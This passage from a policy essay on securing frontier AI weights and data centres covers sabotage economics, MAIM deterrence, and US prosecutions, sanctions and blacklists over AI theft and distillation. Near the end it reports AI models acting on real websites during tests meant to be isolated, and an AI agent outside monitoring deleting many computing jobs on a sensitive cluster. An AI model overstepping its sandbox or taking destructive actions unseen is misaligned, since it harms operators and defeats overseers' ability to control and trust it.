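The defender can also afford to spend far more than a drone's price to stop it. A $1 million interceptor costs 20 times as much as the drone in this example, but it is still cheap if it prevents $100 million of damage. The defender is vulnerable when the attacker has more drones than the defender has interceptors.

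Retaliation is usually the worst consequence a state faces for launching a strike. Iran was already under attack, so hitting data centres probably added little to the punishment it faced. A state at peace would risk starting a war by doing the same. The Gulf strikes show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that China, for instance, would bomb one.

Covert sabotage carries less risk. In November 2024 Harris and Harris visited a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. When asked how long repairs would take, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." The site was worth about $2 billion. Assuming a five-year useful life for illustration, the outage would waste $200 million to $400 million of that value, at least 10,000 times the cost of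 the attack.

Harris and Harris redacted the component and the method, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The $20,000 is one operator's estimate and assumes that the attacker already has the parts. The repair time looks plausible after the Gulf attacks, although AWS has had to work in a war zone. TIME reports a similar attempted attack on an unnamed component at another data centre, which would have been offline for months if the attack had worked.

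According to one of the operators, simple, inexpensive additions to the site would block the cheapest versions of the attack. A developer should probably make these changes before paying for anything more ambitious, since they could make a $20,000 attack much harder.

### Spare parts, dispersal and bunkers

Many important components have waiting lists of several years, so a developer can shorten an outage by buying spares in advance. A $50 billion site with a useful life of five years wastes about $830 million for every month it stands idle. Suppose a set of spares costs $500 million, or 1 per cent of the site's price (again an illustrative figure). If a serious attack is certain, the spares pay for themselves if they shorten the outage by 18 days. If the chance of an attack is only 10 per cent over the site's life, they must shorten it by six months. Spares also make sabotage less useful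 to a rival that makes the parts and could delay replacements.

The Emirati government is considering more drastic changes. It originally planned a single campus of 26 square kilometres but now expects to spread most of the capacity across the country, according to Reuters' sources. It may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The plans also include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost, and G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

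Dispersal limits what an attacker can destroy at once. If a five-gigawatt campus is split into five equal sites, losing one removes only a fifth of the computing power. This suits a service that answers customers' requests, because each site can run its own copies of a model. Training is harder to divide, because longer distances slow the constant exchange of data between chips, so the owner gets less useful computing for the same money. *Guerre en Iran*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that splitting the campus will lengthen construction and raise its cost.

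Dispersal can also make theft easier if it means keeping more copies of the weights. A developer could avoid this by keeping its best models at a few sites and using the other sites for less sensitive work.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. Excavation and cooling also take time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt site would lose $5 billion, a tenth of its construction cost, in addition to the cost of excavation.

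Brookings warns that available air defences are expensive and may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. An attacker can also hit the power supply instead of the data centre, so the owner has to protect power lines and substations or generate power on site.

A data centre's location also affects its risk of being hit. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted. Being near the base may mean better air defences, but missiles aimed at the base could hit the data centre instead. Defense.info, a defence website, argues that combining military and commercial work in one facility, once efficient, is now a liability. Separate buildings cost more, but they give an enemy less reason to attack the commercial one.

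### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

All of these measures assume that sabotage should be prevented, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could be useful. Under the paper's idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states will hold back from using AI to dominate the world because their rivals could sabotage the attempt.

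Rivals would fear a country that alone had superintelligence, because it might invent weapons that overwhelmed them and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful intentions would reassure them. The most likely route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly, or the developer could lose control of the resulting systems. Either would give other states a reason to intervene.

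Frontier AI projects are easy for a rival to damage. The data centres are huge, security at most companies is poor, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the options from least to most severe, starting with cyberattacks and unattributed damage to cables or power connections, then the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear weapons.

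The name MAIM, short for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. This makes it closer to what Snyder called deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

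Under the proposal, states would also make the threat of sabotage more predictable. Governments would discuss which activities were unacceptable, use mild sabotage before severe sabotage, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. The aim is to prevent a reckless race for some years, until a better agreement is possible.

### Security that could provoke a strike

On this view, a government should judge each security measure partly by how it affects a rival's ability to intervene.

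| Protection | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Upload limits; keys held at another site | Slows it or makes the stolen files unreadable | Almost none |
| Vetting staff and checking suppliers | Makes it harder | Makes covert sabotage harder |
| Isolated networks | Makes it much harder | Makes cyberattacks harder, and hides progress from rivals |
| Spare parts | None | Shortens the outage |
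| Bunkers, dispersal and air defence | Little, though dispersal may make it easier | Makes strikes harder |

Upload limits fit MAIM well because they keep weights away from terrorists and criminals, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want, but still let a rival government disrupt the project if it becomes alarmed. A bunker may provoke an attack. If a rival expects the bunker to put the project beyond reach in two years, the best time to attack is before it opens. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

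Delaney goes further, arguing that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker security would let rivals see what was happening and stop it with a cyberattack instead of a missile. This contradicts the SL5 Task Force, whose standard is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Following Delaney's advice would also leave weights within reach of the intelligence agencies that most want them.

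Preventing theft can make a rival more desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models. Delaney similarly suggests that China may see no need to attack while it can still steal American weights and keep up. The danger is greatest if a rival loses the ability to disrupt and the ability to steal at the same time. A government could reduce this danger by starting with measures that affect only theft, and by letting rivals verify some limits on what it is building before it stops them from observing its work.

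### Critics of MAIM

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state that gives up an AI project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is wrecked by a rival, so it has little reason to stop voluntarily. Suppose dominance would be worth $10 trillion to a government and the project costs $500 billion (both figures are illustrative). Ignoring other penalties, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 per cent chance of surviving sabotage. To deter the attempt, rivals would need at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping it.

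Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help. A determined state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences once it expected a strong response. This reply fits poorly with their advice against hardening, because the threat of sabotage gives a state its best reason to harden.

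Other critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections. They add that a threat need not specify an exact threshold, since American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons but have not said how devastating it would have to be.

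Peter Wildeford and Delaney raised the problem of attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. An anonymous attack can do the same damage, but it is a poor way to tell a government which activity its rival objects to. Harris and Harris want American data centres secure enough that any successful attack can be traced, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. Better attribution would weaken MAIM by deterring saboteurs.

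The most serious objection is the risk of war. Rehman and colleagues fear that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but argue that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would raise the chance of a Taiwan crisis becoming a war, and Delaney notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

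Jacob Stokes, in a 2026 report for the think tank CNAS, questions how much is at stake. A country that built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. Governments that believed this would have less reason to attack. Stokes also discusses stealing China's technology as an alternative to bombing its data centres, so American planners face the choice between theft and sabotage too.

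Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Although Delaney considers each step more likely than not, together the estimates imply only about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. These figures are one analyst's judgements.

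### How much time a strike would buy

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow AI development but probably not stop it permanently. A 2026 quantitative model estimates how much delay the United States or China could cause by destroying the other's computing power.

The model measures progress in "effective compute", which accounts for the number and speed of chips and the efficiency of the algorithms they run. It projects each country's computing power and has China's share of the world total falling from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. More computing also speeds up research into better algorithms. The analyst then removed some of the computing and recalculated when each country would reach superintelligence.

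| What the attacker destroys | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Advanced chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both | A similar peak, with less loss of effect in later attacks |
| Both, then 90% of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

Destroying existing chips achieves little because new ones arrive quickly. Suppose a country's computing stock doubles every year (an illustrative rate) and an attacker destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories intact. The country returns to its old level in about 11 months. A project that needed four times the old level would be delayed by only three and a half months.

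No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years in any of the scenarios. Attacking earlier would work better, but governments would then have less evidence that an attack was necessary. The attacker would also need to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. China would find this especially hard, because it has less ability to strike across the Pacific and depends partly on the same chip supply.

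The victim can also reallocate its surviving computing power. If its government gave 90 per cent of it to the leading developer, that would nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan, the same reallocation could leave the leading developer with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

These estimates assume that the victim keeps building as fast as before, whatever the cost. Investors may be less willing to keep building, as the changes to the Emirati campus suggest, although a superpower that feared for its survival might pay for the construction itself. The model also covers only attacks on computing power. Killing researchers or secretly corrupting a training run could have quite different effects.

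If the model is roughly right, destroying data centres is a poor substitute for stealing weights when the target is a superpower with many sites. The attacker would risk nuclear war to delay its rival by a few years at most, and would still not have the weights. A smaller country or a company with one large site is more vulnerable because it has no other clusters to reassign, so an attack could stop its work until repairs are finished.

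## Punishing theft after it happens

A government that cannot stop every theft of model weights can still threaten to punish the thieves. The threat works only if the victim can detect the theft and identify the thieves, and if the victim's government is able and willing to impose a penalty that would hurt them.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose a would-be thief sees a 50 per cent chance that the owner will notice, a 60 per cent chance that investigators will then identify the culprit, and a 30 per cent chance that the government will then act (all three figures are illustrative). The thief then sees a 9 per cent chance of punishment, so a $500 million penalty has an expected cost of only $45 million. Doubling the penalty would add $45 million to that expected cost, while convincing the thief that the government is 90 per cent likely to act would add $90 million.

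### Prosecution

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is the case against Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Prosecutors alleged that he copied confidential files to his personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to link thousands of processors into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

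While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document saying the company only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, so that he would seem to be at the office.

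In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence could not prove that Ding had known of or intended such a benefit when he took the files.

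On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which the judge considered too little for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts restored.

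Investigators knew who had taken the files and where he had put them, but prosecutors could not prove he had done so for China's government. A state that wanted model weights could exploit this by having a private company recruit an insider.

The sentence also came more than four years after the first upload. Ord cites an estimate that training costs fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, model weights stolen on the day of the upload would have saved a thief less than 1 per cent of their original training cost by the time Ding was sentenced. His imprisonment may deter other employees, but it came too late to limit what anyone gained from the files.

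Courts can be much harsher. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, received 87 months in prison for selling eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Federal guidelines base theft sentences largely on financial loss, which is hard to prove when the owner still has everything the thief copied. Prosecutors might find model weights easier to value than engineering documents, because a developer can show what a model cost to train.

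### Sanctions

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, lets the United States punish people its courts cannot reach. It applies to foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. It also covers their backers, the companies they control, and those companies' chief executives and directors.

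Once the president has determined that a foreign company meets this test, the law requires at least five penalties from a list of twelve. The list includes freezing the company's American assets, banning Americans from investing in it and blocking loans of more than $10 million from American banks. A foreign individual loses access to any American property and cannot get a visa. No penalty applies until the president makes the determination, and more than three years passed before anyone used the law.

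The law's first targets, on 24 February 2026, were Operation Zero, the Russian broker in the Williams case; its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk; and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding notes that Zelenyuk probably set up the affiliate partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks. So at least one of the law's targets had probably already prepared for sanctions.

On 19 October the State Department used the same law against Zhisuan, the venture firm MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

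Zhisuan may have had little to lose outside China, but MiraclePlus has more. It grew out of the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, and two companies it has backed are considering listings in Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, received no warning and is in talks to have the sanctions lifted. If MiraclePlus did invest, the sanctions give other venture firms a strong reason to ask founders where their technology came from, but if its denial is true, the United States has punished a firm that was not involved.

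### Export blacklists and chips

The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed firm, and the department will probably refuse it. In December 2020 the department added 59 Chinese entities at once. According to the government statement in STL.News' *U.S. Imposes New Sanctions on People’s Republic of China Actors*, the grounds for listing 19 of them included more than a dozen thefts of trade secrets.

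A company can often escape a blacklist by changing its name or working through a related company. After the United States restricted Sugon, a Chinese server maker, in 2019, Sugon's leaders formed a new company, Nettrix, with Sugon's technology and customers. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms* reports that the United States did not add Nettrix to the list until 2025. Intel and IBM also resumed business with subsidiaries of Inspur, another server maker, soon after the United States blacklisted the parent company in 2023.

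The Atlantic Council, a think tank, compares this evasion to the spyware industry, where vendors open subsidiaries in new countries when one country tightens its rules. It recommends following owners and senior staff from one company to the next instead of relying on lists of names. A company that evades a blacklist still has to pay for lawyers, new entities and middlemen.

A listing should hurt an AI company most by cutting off its supply of chips, but the United States already withholds its best chips from China in general. A Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 extends this restriction to data centres in other countries, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. The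 rule counts linked sites together, so a cloud provider cannot avoid it by splitting the computing among several buildings.

These restrictions make withholding chips a weaker punishment, because they apply to every Chinese company whether or not it steals. A company that already cannot buy the best chips loses less when the United States blacklists it. The United States could still withhold less advanced chips, of which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland. The defence package before Congress could reduce that trade because, along with the Chip Security Act, it includes two other bills meant to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

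Developers can impose a smaller penalty themselves by cutting off access to their models. In June 2026 OpenAI suspended users affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba over suspected distillation. A company can do this within hours based on its own logs, without having to persuade a court or the government. But suspended users can return through a reseller, and losing access to a model hardly matters to a thief who already has its weights.

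### Distillation as a test

No government has had to decide how to punish a confirmed theft of frontier model weights. The closest recent test of the US government's willingness to punish one is distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation is not weight theft, but it shares some features that matter to punishment: developers detected it, accusers named the companies responsible, and some of those companies do business abroad. It remained uncertain whether the government would act.

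In a June letter to a Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had earlier made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek was copying its models.

Also in June, news emerged that the government had delayed blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A committee of several agencies had approved them for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the additions, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). American officials had by then accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and of using shell companies to get restricted chips, so the case against it did not rest on distillation alone. The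 department had added no new entries to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

One reason was fear of a quarrel with Beijing, which dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chip makers and arms manufacturers need. Nye's entanglement worked in reverse here, because the victim's dependence on Chinese minerals restrained the punishment. The same dependence would restrain punishment for the theft of weights just as much.

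The US government continued to threaten penalties anyway. On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft (Güldoğan, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based AI firms of large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). By 15 October the government had still not blacklisted any company for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

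On 23 November the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, and six other companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert restricted chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that Alibaba denies any diversion and will challenge the decision. Alibaba has some reason for optimism, since an American judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on the company in October. A former official doubted that the listing would do much, because it lacked a provision extending it to chips made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced ones.

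The United States has been willing to punish chip diversion and the theft of files from Google, but by early December it had not publicly punished distillation. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably conclude that it can distil American models without much risk of US punishment. That conclusion would be less safe for stealing weights, which would be a more serious and more obvious crime.

### A bill to force a decision

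Congress has considered making punishment more likely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model to extract its capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model. The queries must also get around access controls, use false credentials or break terms that forbid such use. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

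As introduced in April, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify the attackers. The department would publish a list of their names, and officials would then have to vote on whether to add firms that made later attacks to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets. Because the vote would concern attacks made after the first assessment, a company would have some reason to stop. Requiring a vote would also make it harder for officials to leave a case undecided, as they did with DeepSeek, although they could still vote no.

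The bill might not cover the theft of weights by hacking, despite its title, because its definition depends on querying a model. Sanctions under the 2023 trade-secrets law would fit that crime better.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million by 2031 and expects "very few additional people and entities" to face fines or other penalties under American law. That forecast does not cover the harm to blacklisted companies.

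The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then proposed attaching it to a larger bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The tracker in The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* still lists the April committee vote as the bill's latest action and shows no vote in the full House or Senate. The bill is not among the three technology bills that leaders cleared for the defence package in December.

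Other responses rely on denial. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, would have NIST and industry write voluntary standards for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Anthropic has already stopped users from editing a conversation's history, begun charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports Anthropic's estimate that these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent. They also cost Anthropic revenue and may inconvenience honest customers, and distillers can move to a developer with weaker defences.

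### Is distillation theft?

American officials and companies describe large-scale distillation as theft because the distiller gets much of the benefit of expensive research without paying for it. Such distillation also violates the developers' terms of use. The House select committee on China wants the government to treat it as industrial espionage and to refer cases for prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

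China's commerce ministry rejects this. In a statement on 27 July it called the threat of sanctions "AI hegemony" and accused Washington of a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) adds that the ministry pointed to Chinese models released at about the same time as the leading American ones, and to nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models.

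The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because distillation is a common way to build smaller models. But opening thousands of false accounts to avoid a ban is deceptive, unlike training on an open model's output under a licence that permits it. The best American argument is therefore about how the distillers got access.

Existing law makes it harder to treat distillation itself (training one model on another's answers) as theft. American trade-secret law prohibits acquiring secrets by improper means but allows reverse engineering, which means learning how a product works by studying it. Because a developer sells its model's answers to customers, it would have to show that the distiller used improper means to acquire something secret through those answers.

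Weights do not raise this difficulty. A developer that keeps its weights private has never sold them to anyone, and breaking into a computer is a crime in both China and the United States. A government accused of stealing weights would more likely deny the theft than defend it. The dispute would then be about evidence, and a watermark that survived in the weights could strengthen that evidence.

### The 2015 agreement

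In one well-studied case, threats may have changed a major power's behaviour. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for such hacking, and in August newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. That September, during a visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping agreed with Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete.

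In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye studied 262 network intrusions between 2013 and 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interests. It found that the number of intrusions had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and observers have explained it in several ways.

| Explanation | For | Against |
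|---|---|---|
| American pressure worked | The fall began soon after the charges, and China agreed to terms soon after the reports of sanctions | None of the officers stood trial, and the United States never imposed the sanctions |
| Xi was taking control of the army | He was fighting corruption and had reason to stop officers from hacking for private profit | The main reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came after most of the fall |
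| Hackers became better at hiding | Intelligence services were taking over from noisier army units | Hiding alone might not produce so large a fall so quickly |
| Hackers moved to other countries | The agreement gave them a reason to leave American firms alone | FireEye also saw a fall across 25 other countries |

Several of these explanations are probably true. The threat of sanctions could have given Xi another reason to discipline officers he already wanted to control. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its figures don't show how many hackers stopped and how many learned to avoid detection.

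The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China was breaking the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies that manage other firms' computers, which gave them a way into many of those firms at once. The department said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service.

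The episode still suggests how to make a threat more effective. The United States prepared specific sanctions, let China learn of them before a summit that both leaders wanted to go well, and offered a way to avoid them. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security, so China could accept it without giving that up. That exception would be a serious problem for model weights, because a government that stole a frontier model for its army or its spies could say that the agreement did not cover the theft.

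### Continuous disruption

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think the United States has relied too much on threats of punishment. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they accept that deterrence can work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. But most hostile operations are much smaller. States are in constant contact through connected networks, and new flaws keep appearing, so an attacker always has another opportunity. It can make large gains through many intrusions, none of which seems serious enough to justify a major response.

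Proponents of persistent engagement argue that a defender who waits for an attack and then retaliates lets the attacker choose when and where to act. They want the defender to continually look for hostile operations, expose the attackers' tools and disrupt their servers. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted the idea in 2018. The approach succeeds if attackers achieve less over time, even if they keep trying.

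This approach is attractive for protecting weights because disruption can come before the theft. To illustrate how long it might delay a theft, suppose an intelligence agency needs 12 uninterrupted months to prepare and carry one out, and each disruption forces it to start over.

| Chance of disruption each month | Chance of finishing at the first attempt | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months |
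| 10% | 28% | 25 months |
| 20% | 7% | 68 months |

With a 20 per cent chance of disruption each month, the theft would take more than five years on average, and the model the agency first wanted would be long out of date by then. Real disruptions destroy only part of an attacker's work, so the true delay would be shorter. AI agents that can rebuild servers and rewrite tools would shorten it further.

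Criminals can recover quickly from disruption. In autumn 2020 Cyber Command and Microsoft separately disrupted Trickbot, a large network of infected computers. Its operators lost time and machines but continued to infect new victims. A defender that breaks into an attacker's servers may also reveal its own tools and damage computers in a third country. The attacker may mistake the intrusion for preparation for war.

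Persistent engagement is also less suited to protecting weights than to countering ordinary espionage. Fischerkeller and Harknett focus mainly on losses that build up over many operations, which a defender can greatly reduce by defeating 95 intrusions in 100. But if the intruders copy the same weights in each of the other five, the defender has lost the model as completely as if all 100 had succeeded.

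Disruption requires less certainty about who the attacker is than punishment does. A defender can shut down a hostile server before proving who rented it, although the defender must first find the server. Disruption doesn't work against an employee who takes the weights on a hard drive and never uses a hostile server. A government therefore has reason to use disruption against foreign hackers and prosecution against insiders. The two can also support each other. In March 2025 a federal judge authorised the FBI to seize a server account and web domains allegedly used for hacking, around the time that prosecutors made public their case against two Chinese hackers.

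### Whom punishment reaches

| Attacker | What it can lose | Where the threat is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Career, liberty, right to stay in the country | Light sentences, or escape abroad |
| Company with foreign business | Customers, investors, chips and cloud services | The government's fear of a trade dispute |
| Start-up that works only at home | Little, though its investors may have more | Finding a penalty that hurts |
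| Hacker working for a state | Foreign travel and foreign bank accounts | Protection by that state |
| Intelligence service | Hidden access and secret tools, if the victim exposes them | Detection, attribution and the size of the penalty |

Willkie reports that the two hackers in the March 2025 case remained fugitives despite arrest warrants and rewards of $2 million each. One of them, Yin Kecheng, was affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, according to the Treasury Department statement in Homeland Security News Wire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon*. A warrant may stop such a person from traveling abroad, but his employer has no reason to hand him over and may reward him for his work.

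The same statement lists sanctions on three other Chinese cybersecurity companies in the previous ten months. Those sanctions had not stopped the hacking, since Treasury also accused Yin of involvement in a recent computer break-in at its own offices. They may have prevented some attacks, but a hacking contractor whose main customer is its own government can manage without American banks.

To punish the intelligence service itself, the victim's government would have to penalize the state behind it, for instance by imposing tariffs, expelling diplomats or limiting trade more widely. Such measures also hurt the country that imposes them.

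The company that receives the stolen weights may be easier to punish than the spies who took them. An intelligence service may need a commercial laboratory's engineers and chips to make full use of a model, and that laboratory may have foreign customers to lose. The 2023 law covers those who knowingly benefit from a theft, so the United States could threaten the laboratory even if it could not punish the spies. The threat would give the laboratory's managers a reason to refuse the weights, if their own government let them. It would not deter an agency that kept the model for itself.

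## Judging whether attackers are deterred

Deterrence is hard to verify because it succeeds when no attack happens. If a year passes without a known attempt to steal a developer's weights, attackers may have considered a theft and decided against it. It may also be that nobody was interested, or that someone copied the weights without being detected.

### What a quiet year can show

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts the year thinking these three explanations equally likely. The analyst expects a quiet year 95 per cent of the time if attackers are deterred, 99 per cent if they are not interested, and 90 per cent if a spy service is stealing the weights. After a quiet year, the analyst should revise the three chances to 33, 35 and 32 per cent, and so has learned almost nothing.

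Undetected theft is a serious possibility. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, points out that most of the targets on leaked US National Security Agency lists never appear in public reports of break-ins.

Anthropic had some months in 2026 that seemed quiet but were not. Its models acted on real websites during tests that were meant to be isolated. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In another case, an AI agent outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Staff found out because of the deletion, according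 to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document. The theft of weights would not leave that sign, because copying them deletes nothing.

Some evidence helps to distinguish between the explanations. Intruders who scan the systems around the weights, meet a strong barrier and leave were at least interested. A fake copy of the weights on a weaker server can also reveal interest. If intruders target the fake and leave the real one alone, the barriers probably influenced them, although a skilled service might recognise the bait. If distillation or approaches to researchers increase just after a developer hardens its servers, theft may have become less attractive. If activity falls on every route at once, the attackers may have lost interest, or they may have learned to hide.

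### Simulated attacks

A developer can test how hard its weights are to steal without waiting for a real attempt. Miles Brundage (2025), in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, wants well-funded testers to attack frontier developers repeatedly. Their budget matters because a developer that can stop a $10,000 attack may not be able to stop a $10 million one.

A developer can use the break-even rule to work out how much testing would be enough. The next table again assumes a model worth $2 billion to a foreign state, and gives the number of full-scale attempts that would all have to fail before the developer could be 95 per cent confident that attacking does not pay.

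| Cost of each attempt | Expected penalty | Break-even chance | Failed attempts needed | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | 0.5% | 598 | $6 billion |
| $50 million | None | 2.5% | 119 | $6 billion |
| $50 million | $150 million | 10% | 29 | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | None | 50% | 5 | $5 billion |

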